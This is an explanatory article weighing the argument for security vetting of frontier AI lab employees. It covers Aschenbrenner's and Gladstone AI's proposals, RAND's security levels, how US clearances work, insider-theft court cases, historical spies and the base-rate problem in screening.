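# The insider-threat argument for security vetting of frontier AI lab staff

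## The argument and the secrets it would protect

The insider-threat argument for security vetting is that leading AI companies should screen their staff much as governments screen people who handle state secrets. Its proponents worry that a single employee could give a rival state, usually China, a finished AI system or the methods for building one.

Frontier labs are the companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that train the most capable AI models. A trained model consists of a very large file of numbers, called its model weights, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model. Labs also hold algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for building better or cheaper models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, uses the term "algorithmic insights" for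 these methods, including ways of designing and training a model, improving it after the main training, and running it more cheaply.

A lab can keep its model weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods exist in code, internal documents, chat messages and the heads of the people who devised them. Some of the most valuable methods are also short. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say, for example, that an overheard phone call could have revealed the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Stolen weights work immediately, while a stolen training method must first be used to train a model. It can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. A thief without those can still sell the method to someone who has them.

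In this debate, an insider is a person with authorised access who leaks information, whether by choice, under pressure, as a planted agent or through carelessness. Security vetting means checking a person's background, finances and foreign ties before they are given sensitive access and while they have it. Companies can do some of this themselves, but only a government can grant a security clearance, which is a formal decision that a person may see classified information.

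### Aschenbrenner's premises

OpenAI fired the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for leaking internal information. He maintains that the real cause was a memo he wrote attacking the company's security, but OpenAI denies this (Goldman 2025, *Fortune*). He now runs an AI hedge fund, which sold most of its listed holdings in a liquidity crisis in July 2026. It still manages more than $10 billion, including an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic (Hedgeweek, *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, November 2026).

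He made the case for vetting in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his long essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He does not number his premises, but they come to five:

1. The secrets are worth a large lead. A rival who steals the weights of a very advanced model, or the methods behind it, saves years of work and enormous sums.
2. Rival states will spend heavily to get them. Once China's leaders grasp what is at stake, Aschenbrenner expects billions of dollars, thousands of people and even special-operations teams.
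3. Thousands of people across the labs have access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers.
4. Only dozens of people at a given lab need the key details of any one breakthrough, so the lab can vet, wall off and monitor them.
5. Only governments can vet people intensively and threaten leakers with prison, and only they know from experience how state attackers work.

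Aschenbrenner concludes that labs should tighten security at once. As they near artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work, they should accept a level of protection that requires government help. He lists severe personnel measures, including "extreme" vetting and security clearances, regular integrity tests, constant monitoring, strict limits on what each person knows, and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave" (he does not specify whether this means the building, the job or the country). Researchers would work only inside a SCIF, a facility that meets government standards for handling secret material, and nobody could run code without sign-off from several people. He says he is not an expert on clearances and refers readers to RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights.

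Much of the practical case depends on Aschenbrenner's figure of "dozens" of people per breakthrough, because vetting a few dozen sounds manageable, while vetting thousands of researchers to an intelligence agency's standard would be a vast undertaking. He gives no source for the figure and concedes that a larger group may need to know the high-level idea. For a compact method, that idea may be most of what a competent rival needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that labs cannot use many techniques without sharing them with engineers and IT staff. They also note that outsiders can work out some secrets from the product alone, such as the concept of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Vetting cannot protect such secrets once the model is on sale.

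The "thousands" have probably multiplied. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites growth in AI-lab headcount of roughly 140% a year since the release of ChatGPT. The complaint about lax security may have become less accurate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers might already be taking the basic protective measures, though those fall far short of what Aschenbrenner has in mind.

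### What two years of secrets are worth

Researchers usually measure progress in methods by the fall in compute, the amount of calculation needed to train a model of a fixed ability. If that amount halves every *h* months, a developer whose methods are *t* months out of date needs 2^(t/h) times as much compute as one with current methods to reach the same ability.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the compute requirement halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, two years of secrets are worth 2^(24/8) = 8 times the compute. Aschenbrenner assumes a gain of half an order of magnitude a year, or 10^(0.5 × 2) = 10 times over two years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the halving time as 8.4 months, but the estimate is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, so two years of secrets could be worth from about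 3 to about 40 times the compute.

Newer estimates are higher but no more certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines scores from many standard tests into one scale of ability and compares them with the compute used to train each model. Its central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls sixfold a year, with a range from no fall to fiftyfold. In February 2026 Anson Ho reviewed the literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess was tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, though he warned that it might change from day to day. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

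| Source | Fall in compute needed per year | Value of two years' progress |
|---|---|---|
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | about 3× | 8× |
| Situational Awareness | about 3.2× | 10× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× (1× to 50×) | 36× (1× to 2,500×) |
| Epoch AI | 10× (2× to 50×) | 100× (4× to 2,500×) |

The last column, which squares the yearly rate, overstates what a leaker could hand over, because the rival would have learned something in those two years from public papers or its own research. If the rival would have made half the progress unaided, measured on a logarithmic scale, the secrets are worth only the square root of the figure in the table, or 2.8 times instead of 8 and 10 times instead of 100.

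Ho suspects that most of the gains come from better training data. Nobody could memorize a large dataset, but someone might memorize a recipe for producing one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces 72% of the measured gain, again on a logarithmic scale, to the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. Developers published both ideas. The historical rate therefore describes a period of open publication, as Aschenbrenner acknowledges, and his argument holds only if the unpublished discoveries made since then are comparably large. They may be, but if progress comes in rare, large steps, most secrets are worth little, and a lab deciding whom to vet may not know in advance which few are worth a great deal.

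The transformer's advantage also grew with scale. In the experiments that Epoch AI reproduces, it rose from 6.3-fold at a small amount of training compute to 26-fold at thirty times that amount. A thief with a small cluster would therefore gain much less from such a method than a state with large data centres. For a well-equipped rival, a severalfold gain from stealing two years' worth of secrets seems a reasonable guess, but a hundredfold gain seems too high. Even a severalfold gain would be substantial, since Aschenbrenner estimates that US export controls on chips raise Chinese labs' compute costs perhaps threefold.

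### Whether security would cost the lead it protects

Situational Awareness gives three replies to the objection that such security would slow American labs down. First, it treats security as a commons problem, in which a lab that accepts a 10% slowdown loses ground to its competitors, so each lab gains by skimping on security while the country loses. Second, Aschenbrenner argues that the United States does better with 90% of its present speed and a lead than with full speed and no lead, since a rival who steals everything at once erases the lead. Third, he expects the government to impose a crackdown eventually, and thinks extreme measures would disrupt research far more if labs had to adopt them from scratch than if they built up to them gradually.

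Whether security is worth a loss of speed depends on how much it slows the lab and how much leakage it prevents. Let *s* be a lab's speed relative to today and *f* the share of its discoveries that leak. Its exclusive output is then s × (1 − f), a crude measure of the lead it can hold. Suppose half of all discoveries leak now, and vetting together with other controls cuts that to a quarter. At 90% speed the lab keeps 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, against 0.5 today, so the controls help. If the same controls slow the lab by 40%, it keeps only 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 and is better off without them. Aschenbrenner offers the 10% slowdown as an illustration and cites no measurement. The strictest measures may slow a lab more than that. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the conflict between security and productivity to be sharper for methods than for weights, because protecting what people know means restricting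 their daily work.

The commons argument is stronger, but it gives little reason to hope that labs will vet voluntarily. If each lab gains by skimping on vetting, the remedy is a rule that binds all of them. One can accept the argument against delay without sharing the forecast of a crackdown. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise labs that may one day need top-level protection to plan now for the parts that take a long time, including personnel security programmes.

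Some critics reply that America could leak secrets and still stay ahead. Aschenbrenner answers that a lead of one or two years would leave time to make very powerful systems safe, but a lead of one or two months would not.

### Trading firms and graphite

Aschenbrenner cites quantitative trading firms such as Jane Street as evidence that private companies can keep secrets. People have told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage, yet these firms keep it. The comparison is a fair answer to the claim that ideas in people's heads are impossible to protect. It is also in tension with his premise that only governments can provide the necessary security, since trading firms manage without security clearances. He would reply, reasonably, that these firms face competitors and ordinary economic espionage, and that a state's full effort would be harder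 to withstand.

A lab may also see no sign that its secrets have leaked, whereas a trading firm whose strategy leaks can expect its profits to fall. Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI told The Washington Times (2024) about a lab security official who had ruled out Chinese theft because no comparable Chinese model had appeared. The story is second-hand, but the inference it describes is plainly bad, since a thief has good reason to keep the theft quiet.

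The historical analogy comes from early work on the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor, and he eventually withheld the result at Leo Szilard's urging. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite in 1941 and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and the German project turned to heavy water. According to Aschenbrenner, Bothe had made an error that Fermi's figures would have exposed, and the resulting choice of heavy water doomed the German bomb.

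Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this. They recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data and found that Fermi and Bothe had used the same wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, which put both men's absorption figures out by about 20%. The larger difference was in the graphite itself. Bothe was right that the graphite available to him was unsuitable, because it contained impurities equivalent to 6.6 parts per million of boron, a strong absorber of neutrons, against 1.4 to 3.4 parts in the American samples. American manufacturers started with an exceptionally pure petroleum coke, and Germany's imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940.

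The Germans might still have learned from Fermi's figures that purer graphite was worth looking for, so his silence may have helped a little, but it probably didn't decide the outcome. The episode fits better with RAND's point that a stolen method is of little use to someone who lacks the means to apply it. It also involved no vetting, only a scientist's agreement not to publish, which the leading labs already practice by Aschenbrenner's account.

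### Gladstone AI's version

Edouard Harris and his brother Jeremie, who run Gladstone AI, are the other prominent proponents. They interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), which examines how the US government could build and secure AI far beyond human ability. Their estimate of what is at stake resembles Aschenbrenner's. Researchers they interviewed generally believed that some single insights could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. As proof, they cite three simple techniques that they say raised the compute efficiency of the Chinese lab DeepSeek more than tenfold. The example shows how valuable a compact idea can be, but also that a Chinese lab developed such ideas itself and then published them.

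Aschenbrenner wants to stop leaks from eroding the American labs' lead. The Harrises instead advise the government to assume that China already knows every algorithmic secret those labs hold, and they want to protect future discoveries. Their evidence for this assumption, which is close to a view the investor Marc Andreessen has voiced, is largely the judgement of unnamed officials and lab employees. When they made similar claims about routine theft in 2024, after an investigation coordinated with the State Department, the department told The Washington Times that their assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views.

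Harris and Harris also say much more about who the insiders might be. One senior researcher told them that well over half of the researchers at frontier labs were born abroad and that many are Chinese nationals. The intelligence professionals they interviewed said that the Chinese state pressures such people, and some US citizens of Chinese origin, through relatives and assets in China. The vetting they describe follows from that threat. Investigators would cross-check where a person's family lives and where the person has travelled, monitor communications, and in some cases examine personal phones and laptops.

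Yet the Harrises do not want to exclude foreign researchers, because the project would need them. They propose expanding the Limited Access Authorization programme, which helps US national laboratories employ people from abroad. They are also less impressed than Aschenbrenner by the government's existing vetting system. Security professionals told them that the Top Secret clearance process is too slow and overlooks useful information, much of it public. The Harrises therefore want a better process and an executive order allowing labs to hire and dismiss people based on its results.

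## What vetting would involve, from background check to clearance

Vetting can range from a single background check before someone starts work to years of monitoring, during which staff must get permission to travel and sleep at the workplace. How much vetting a lab needs depends on which attackers it wants to keep out. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five classes and describes a level of security to match each one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scheme from weights to methods in 2026.

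Neither report recommends a level for labs to adopt. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive". A lab decides which secrets to protect and against whom, then looks up roughly what protecting them would require. It might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods.

### RAND's five levels

Each level includes everything below it, and the levels for methods also include the corresponding measures for weights. The table shows the main personnel measures each level adds.

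| Level | Attacker | Attacker's resources for one operation | Added for methods | Added for weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | None | Basic security training |
| 2 | Professional hackers seeking easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Exit procedures for leavers, whistleblower protection | Regular training, mock phishing attacks |
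| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million (a lone insider has less money but more access) | New-hire screening, behavioural monitoring, spot checks | Background checks for all staff, repeated screening for some |
| 4 | Leading states' standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Travel rules, reporting of relationships, exit searches | Stricter insider-threat programme, integrity tests |
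| 5 | Leading states' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Cleared staff, no remote work, possibly on-site housing | Bodyguards and counterintelligence support for key people |

Vetting in the ordinary sense begins at level 3. Level 2 does not address insider threats, which RAND counts among the biggest risks to a lab that stops there. At level 3, a lab checks the background of every employee and, every six months, extensively screens those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. It also runs software that learns how each person normally uses the lab's systems and raises an alert when, say, someone suddenly copies far more data than usual.

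Level 4 extends into employees' private lives. A security team compares building-entry logs with travel records, unusual meetings and the content of staff communications. Employees need approval for foreign travel and must disclose any relationship that could expose them to coercion. They also take compulsory holidays, so that a colleague covering for them might notice misconduct. Even so, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a lab would struggle to detect an employee planted by a foreign state. Their main defence at this level is compartmentalisation, dividing the secrets so that no one person can reach all of them.

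Clearances appear only at level 5, and only for access to specific methods. The lab would restrict these methods to people who had been cleared by a single country or had passed an equivalent check, and would not routinely share them with foreign nationals. Staff in the most sensitive compartments would work in only one compartment and might have to live at or beside the site.

The measures that protect weights depend less on judging character, because a lab can make the file hard to steal. At level 3, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights, through a connection too slow to carry the whole file out in any useful time. At most 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 could make copies. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could never be secure unless the total number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others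 saw no need to cut that far.

At level 4 the lab would run two insider-threat programmes. One would cover anyone with access to its internal network and be comparable to the government's programme for staff who handle classified data. The other would cover people with direct access to the weights and be modelled on the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US military uses for people who work with nuclear weapons. RAND also suggests occasional integrity tests. It is unsure how well they predict behaviour but thinks some kinds deter misconduct.

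At level 5, systems holding the weights would need protection equivalent to that for Top Secret material, but RAND does not explicitly require clearances for the staff. The difference from the 2026 report makes sense, since limiting the speed of a connection does not stop an engineer from leaving with methods they remember. A lab that mainly fears losing its methods therefore has a stronger reason to vet people than one that mainly fears losing its weights.

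### How a US clearance works

A company that wants cleared staff has to go through the following steps:

1. A government agency, or a contractor that already holds a clearance, sponsors the company for a facility clearance. The company cannot apply without a sponsor, as the law firm Cooley explains in Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*. Until the government approves the company, the contractor rule in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, bars both the company and its employees from classified information.
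2. The company puts forward an employee who needs classified access for a contract. Employees cannot put themselves forward.
3. The employee completes a detailed questionnaire about matters such as past jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and debts.
4. Investigators check the answers. Most of them work for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA).
5. Government adjudicators decide whether to trust the person with secrets. They apply a set of guidelines known as SEAD-4, which cover such things as foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability.
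6. Continuous vetting begins. Automated checks search records for new signs of trouble, and officials follow up the alerts. This has largely replaced the old system of reinvestigating people every few years.

A first Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee takes an average of 243 days: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to reach a decision. A Secret clearance takes 197 days, including 117 for the decision. These are DCSA's latest averages for 2026, as reported by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. Investigation takes up less than half of the wait in both cases, so hiring more investigators would solve only part of the problem.

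Older figures look better partly because they omit the slowest cases. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, reports in its *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)* that the fastest 90% of cases across government took an average of 205 days for Top Secret and 92 days for Secret. The statistics are also unreliable. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found inaccurate or incomplete figures in agencies' reporting for the third quarter of fiscal year 2024, including a calculation error by DCSA.

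Many people start work before vetting ends. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, about 80% of the workers whom agencies vet can begin on a preliminary decision, which is based on a clean form, fingerprints and a few quick checks. Only about half of agencies supplied data for that estimate. A preliminary decision gives limited reassurance to a lab worried about a foreign intelligence service, because a well-prepared agent would probably have a clean form.

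Continuous vetting also has a backlog. The Performance Accountability Council reports that alerts awaiting a fuller inquiry rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. While an alert is open, the person can often keep working but may be unable to move to a new project, and contractors complain to DCSA that they can't get a reliable resolution date. In a lab where researchers change projects every few months, these delays could do more damage than the initial wait.

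### Why a lab cannot simply order clearances

The government grants a clearance only when it needs the person to see its classified information. A commercial training method is not classified merely because it is valuable. The recruitment site ClearedJobs.Net writes in *Can a Company Sponsor a Security Clearance?* that the process starts with "a legitimate need, not a hiring wish". A lab with a classified defence contract can obtain clearances for the people who work on it, but it cannot use that contract to clear the team designing its next commercial model.

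Executive Order 13549 provides one way around the contract requirement. It lets a federal agency sponsor private-sector people who are critically involved in protecting or running critical infrastructure, according to *Can You Get a Security Clearance Without a Job Offer?*, also from ClearedJobs.Net. These clearances normally go no higher than Secret, and the lab would still have to persuade an agency to sponsor its staff.

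Citizenship is a harder limit, because only US citizens can hold a clearance. Even a permanent resident, whom export law does not treat as a foreign person, is ineligible. The exception is the Limited Access Authorization, which the Harrises want to expand. According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, it gives access no higher than Secret, for one programme or project, and ends when the project does. The applicant must have a rare skill that the government urgently needs, and the government must generally show that no cleared person can do the job, as ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens* explains. A few exceptional researchers might qualify, but the authorization could not support a whole lab without a large change in the rules.

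### Vetting without a clearance

Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have long employed foreign researchers around restricted technology. Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Employers manage this with a technology control plan, which is written rules on who may use the technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department expects the plan to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

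Khawam and Schnabel argue in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (July 2026) that every frontier lab whose foreign staff might reach controlled information should have a plan. They would adapt one element, logging, for AI. An ordinary company can log who opened which file, but a model can generate controlled information that no file contains, so labs should log what staff ask their internal models and what the models produce.

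For the screening itself, Khawam and Schnabel borrow a test from the rules on arms exports. It looks past nationality to a person's "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, and business or financial ties. The depth of the check rises with the harm the person could do:

- Most staff need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government restricted lists.
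- People who use unreleased models, or who test models for dangerous knowledge of weapons or hacking, need a review of their foreign contacts.
- The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards need more rigorous scrutiny. For the most sensitive roles, the lab can adapt the SEAD-4 guidelines and add a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

The SL5 Task Force, named after RAND's highest level, also proposes graduated vetting and monitoring in its draft standard for AI security.

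Vetting does not remove the need for export licences. Some exceptions let nationals of partner countries receive controlled technology without a licence, but no such exception covers Chinese nationals. An employer must apply for a licence for each Chinese employee and keep them away from the controlled work until it is granted. The government's policy is to refuse such applications for military technical data. Khawam and Schnabel would therefore exclude some Chinese staff from tests designed to draw weapons information out of a model, but let them use models in general.

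This is a sensible way to run an export-control programme, but it only partly fits the insider-threat argument. Export rules concern foreign persons, so they give a lab no reason to look at a citizen with large debts or a grudge. The tiers also depend mainly on what people can do with models and weights. A researcher who has never touched the weights may still know the training method that a rival most wants, so a lab worried about its methods would also have to consider what people know when assigning tiers.

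### An invented lab of 3,000

Suppose a lab with 3,000 staff combines these tiers with RAND's level 3 and does count knowledge of methods. It might arrive at something like this:

| Staff | Most sensitive access | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2,200 | Released products and ordinary business data | Background check, immigration status, restricted lists |
| 600 | Unreleased models, weapons or hacking tests, or part of a secret method | The same, plus a review of foreign contacts and behavioural monitoring |
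| 200 | Privileged access to weights, or a whole secret method | The same, plus a detailed questionnaire, a financial review, screening every six months and continuous vetting |

The 200 consist of 170 people with access to the weights and 30 researchers and managers who know a complete method. The 170 is the maximum under RAND's three caps, assuming nobody is counted under two of them. The split between the other rows is a guess.

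On these numbers the lab would look closely at about 7% of its staff, which seems manageable, but that share depends on how well the lab compartmentalises its secrets. If every engineer can read the shared code and the internal research notes, the 600 belong in the bottom row too, and the group that needs the most intrusive checks grows fourfold. The lab has to compartmentalise first, or it will end up running those checks on nearly every technical employee.

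The checks need people to run them. For level 3, RAND suggests a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of headcount, whichever is larger. Here that means 150 people, though they would also handle cybersecurity and everything else that protects the weights.

The lab would lose much more work to clearances. If all 200 needed Top Secret clearances and could do no sensitive work while they waited, it would lose about 133 person-years of that work (200 × 243 ÷ 365). Preliminary decisions might reduce the loss considerably, but they would not help the non-citizens among the 200, who could not apply at all.

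### California's disclosure law

Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act complicates more thorough background checks. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a job candidate must disclose the nature and scope of the investigation in writing, get the candidate's written permission, and let the candidate request a copy of the report.

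These protections are reasonable against a careless or malicious background check, but they work badly when the investigator is looking for a spy. A report might say that a candidate's former colleague works for a foreign intelligence service, and a candidate who was an agent could learn from it what the investigators knew. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a nonpartisan organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all.

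Khawam and Schnabel offer two remedies. Congress could override the disclosure rules only for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. Alternatively, the government could do the counterintelligence check, keep the evidence and send the lab only a recommendation about access. The second option would also let labs benefit from intelligence that no private investigator has, but a lab might have to turn away a good researcher on grounds it could not examine.

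### The federal offer of help

The government has offered labs some help. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, directs the secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced American AI. The officials had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to do so. The help may include "assisting with personnel vetting", shared intelligence about threats, joint exercises in attacking AI systems and better security for data centres.

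Companies can decline the offer, and vetting is only one form of help that officials may choose to provide. The memorandum does not specify which employees officials would check, what standard they would apply or whether a lab would have to follow their advice. It also does not change the rules on who can hold a clearance. The offer could still be useful, because a government recommendation based on intelligence files would address the gap in commercial background checks without requiring the lab to win a classified contract.

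Another part of the memorandum could make clearances less dependable for labs. It requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though temporary waivers are possible. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets this as covering AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. A lab that lost its classified contracts in such a dispute would also lose the usual grounds for clearing its staff.

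## Whether vetting would stop leaks

Court cases involving three engineers, from Google, xAI and OpenAI, show what some AI company insiders have taken or allegedly tried to take. No court has found that any of the three worked for a foreign government.

### Three engineers

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Prosecutors say he began stealing files three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was courting him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He took thousands of pages about the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

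In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. He upheld the theft counts but called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Each theft count carries up to ten years in prison. The court had scheduled sentencing for 1 September, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

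A background check on Ding in 2019 would probably have found little of use, but later checks might have found more. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) recounts that, while at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founded another. An investigator who looked into his outside business interests every six months could plausibly have found one of these ties, though perhaps only after he had taken some of the files.

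The case of Xuechen Li involves no foreign state. Elon Musk's company xAI sued him in August 2025, alleging that he copied confidential files three days before resigning to join OpenAI. By xAI's account, Li had been one of its first 20 or so engineers and worked on components across all of its technology (PPC Land, *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology*). The company also says that he sold about $7 million of its shares shortly before he left, and that he later admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*, 2025).

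Checking Li for debts and foreign ties would have missed the relevant risk. Giving him access to less of the technology would have reduced the alleged loss, although a start-up with 20 engineers can hardly divide its work that way.

OpenAI staff found a recording device in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording conversations and faces trial on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026).

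Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan to an AI venture. By mid-October they had not said what Alfozan might have wanted the recordings for, according to Associated Press' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026). They opposed his release, objecting that the defence assumed their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Judge Alex Tse granted him bail in November and said there was "no spy story" at present, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

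Alfozan's lawyers told the court that he had lived in the United States for 15 years, had been a permanent resident since 2020 and was about to have his citizenship interview. Export law does not treat permanent residents as foreign persons, so a lab that screened staff only to comply with it would have had no reason to examine him. A wider review of foreign contacts might have revealed the alleged approaches from the royal family, if they had begun by then. Such a review would also flag many people who simply have relatives or bank accounts abroad.

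All three men had worked at their companies for more than a year before the proven or alleged misconduct, which favours checks during employment over checks before it. But these cases include only people whose employers noticed them. A trained agent of a major intelligence service would be harder to notice, so the three cases are poor evidence of how many such agents there are.

### What 20 experts can tell a lab

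Because there were so few cases, RAND turned to expert judgement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways a lab's methods could leak and consulted 20 participants about the threats. The participants rated human intelligence operations, in which an attacker recruits, deceives or plants people, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to leading states. They gave similar ratings to weaknesses in a lab's staff and procedures, including careless talk.

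The ratings make sense for secrets short enough to reveal in conversation. An attacker without a billion-dollar budget can still ask a researcher a friendly question at a conference, and the researcher may not realise that the answer is sensitive.

Twenty specialists can draw up a good list of dangers and say which ones a lab has neglected, but they cannot say how often each kind of leak happens, because feasible attacks may be rare and they have no complete record of successful thefts. Their ratings also don't measure how much vetting would help. Vetting would do little to prevent careless talk, since a loyal researcher with no debts or foreign ties can still reveal too much in conversation. Training staff and limiting the secrets each person knows help more with that.

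### Spies who passed

Governments have long vetted people more thoroughly than AI companies do, and have still employed spies. Katherine Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), a report from the US Defense Department's Personnel Security Research Center, covers 173 Americans involved in known cases of espionage since 1947. Of those who began spying after 1990, roughly 63% had a security clearance.

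That figure is weaker evidence against vetting than it seems, because people without clearances seldom have state secrets to sell. Measuring how much vetting achieves would require comparing vetted staff with unvetted staff who had the same access, and no government is likely to run that experiment.

Two of the best-known American spies began spying years after they were hired. Aldrich Ames joined the CIA in 1962 and began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and offered his services to Soviet military intelligence in 1979. Checks at hiring could not have found plans that neither man had yet made. Ames also passed two polygraph tests while he was spying, even though he had paid $540,000 in cash for a house while on a government salary. Continuous financial checks ought to catch a purchase like that. Ana Montes did not fit the usual pattern, because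 she had already agreed to help Cuba when the Defense Intelligence Agency hired her in 1985. She worked there until her arrest in 2001.

Herbig's findings give some support to vetting. Americans who began spying after 1990 were more likely than earlier spies to have foreign ties and to act from divided loyalties, so an investigator who asked about such ties could have found them. But about two thirds of these spies volunteered rather than being recruited, so a lab that watches only for foreign recruiters would miss people like them.

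Vetting can also fail when officials give too little weight to what it finds. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who worked on the British and American atomic bomb projects, had been a communist in Germany, and British security officials had a report of this on file when they cleared him for secret work in 1941. They reviewed his case more than once, and the Americans accepted British assurances when he came to the United States. In 1945, while working at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, he gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium weapon. Officials had discounted the report partly because they needed physicists. A lab competing for a few exceptional researchers would be under similar pressure.

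### Three spies among 3,000 staff

Even a good check produces mostly false alarms when spies are rare. Suppose three of a lab's 3,000 employees are spies, and its investigators flag 80% of spies and 5% of everyone else. On average they find 2.4 spies (3 × 0.8) and wrongly flag about 150 people (2,997 × 0.05). A flag raises the odds that someone is a spy 16-fold (0.8 ÷ 0.05), but only from 1:999 to about 1:62.

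The US National Academies worked through a similar example in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), with ten spies among 10,000 employees. An examiner can set a low threshold for failing the polygraph to catch most spies, or a high one to avoid failing innocent employees. The table compares those two settings with several ways of running the lab's check.

| Procedure | Spies found | Innocent people flagged | Spies among those flagged |
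|---|---|---|---|
| One check on 3,000 staff, including 3 spies | 2.4 | 150 | 1 in 63 |
| The same check, then an independent second one on those flagged | 1.9 | 7.5 | 1 in 5 |
| One check on 200 staff, including 3 spies | 2.4 | 10 | 1 in 5 |
| Polygraph, low threshold, 10,000 staff, including 10 spies | 8 | 1,598 | 1 in 201 |
| Polygraph, high threshold, same staff | 2 | 39 | 1 in 21 |

The 5% error rate assumed for the imagined lab is optimistic by this standard. At the low threshold, the polygraph wrongly fails 16% of innocent people, or about 480 in a lab of 3,000. The assumed number of spies, three, may also be too high. If there were only one, investigators would still flag the same 150 innocent people and would have a four-in-five chance of finding the spy.

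Defenders of vetting reply that a flag only starts an inquiry, and the second row of the table partly supports them. But the improvement it shows depends on the second check being independent of the first, which it rarely would be. A cover story that satisfied one investigator has a good chance of satisfying the next, and an innocent researcher with relatives in Shanghai would raise the same concern at the second interview. Each round of checks also misses some spies.

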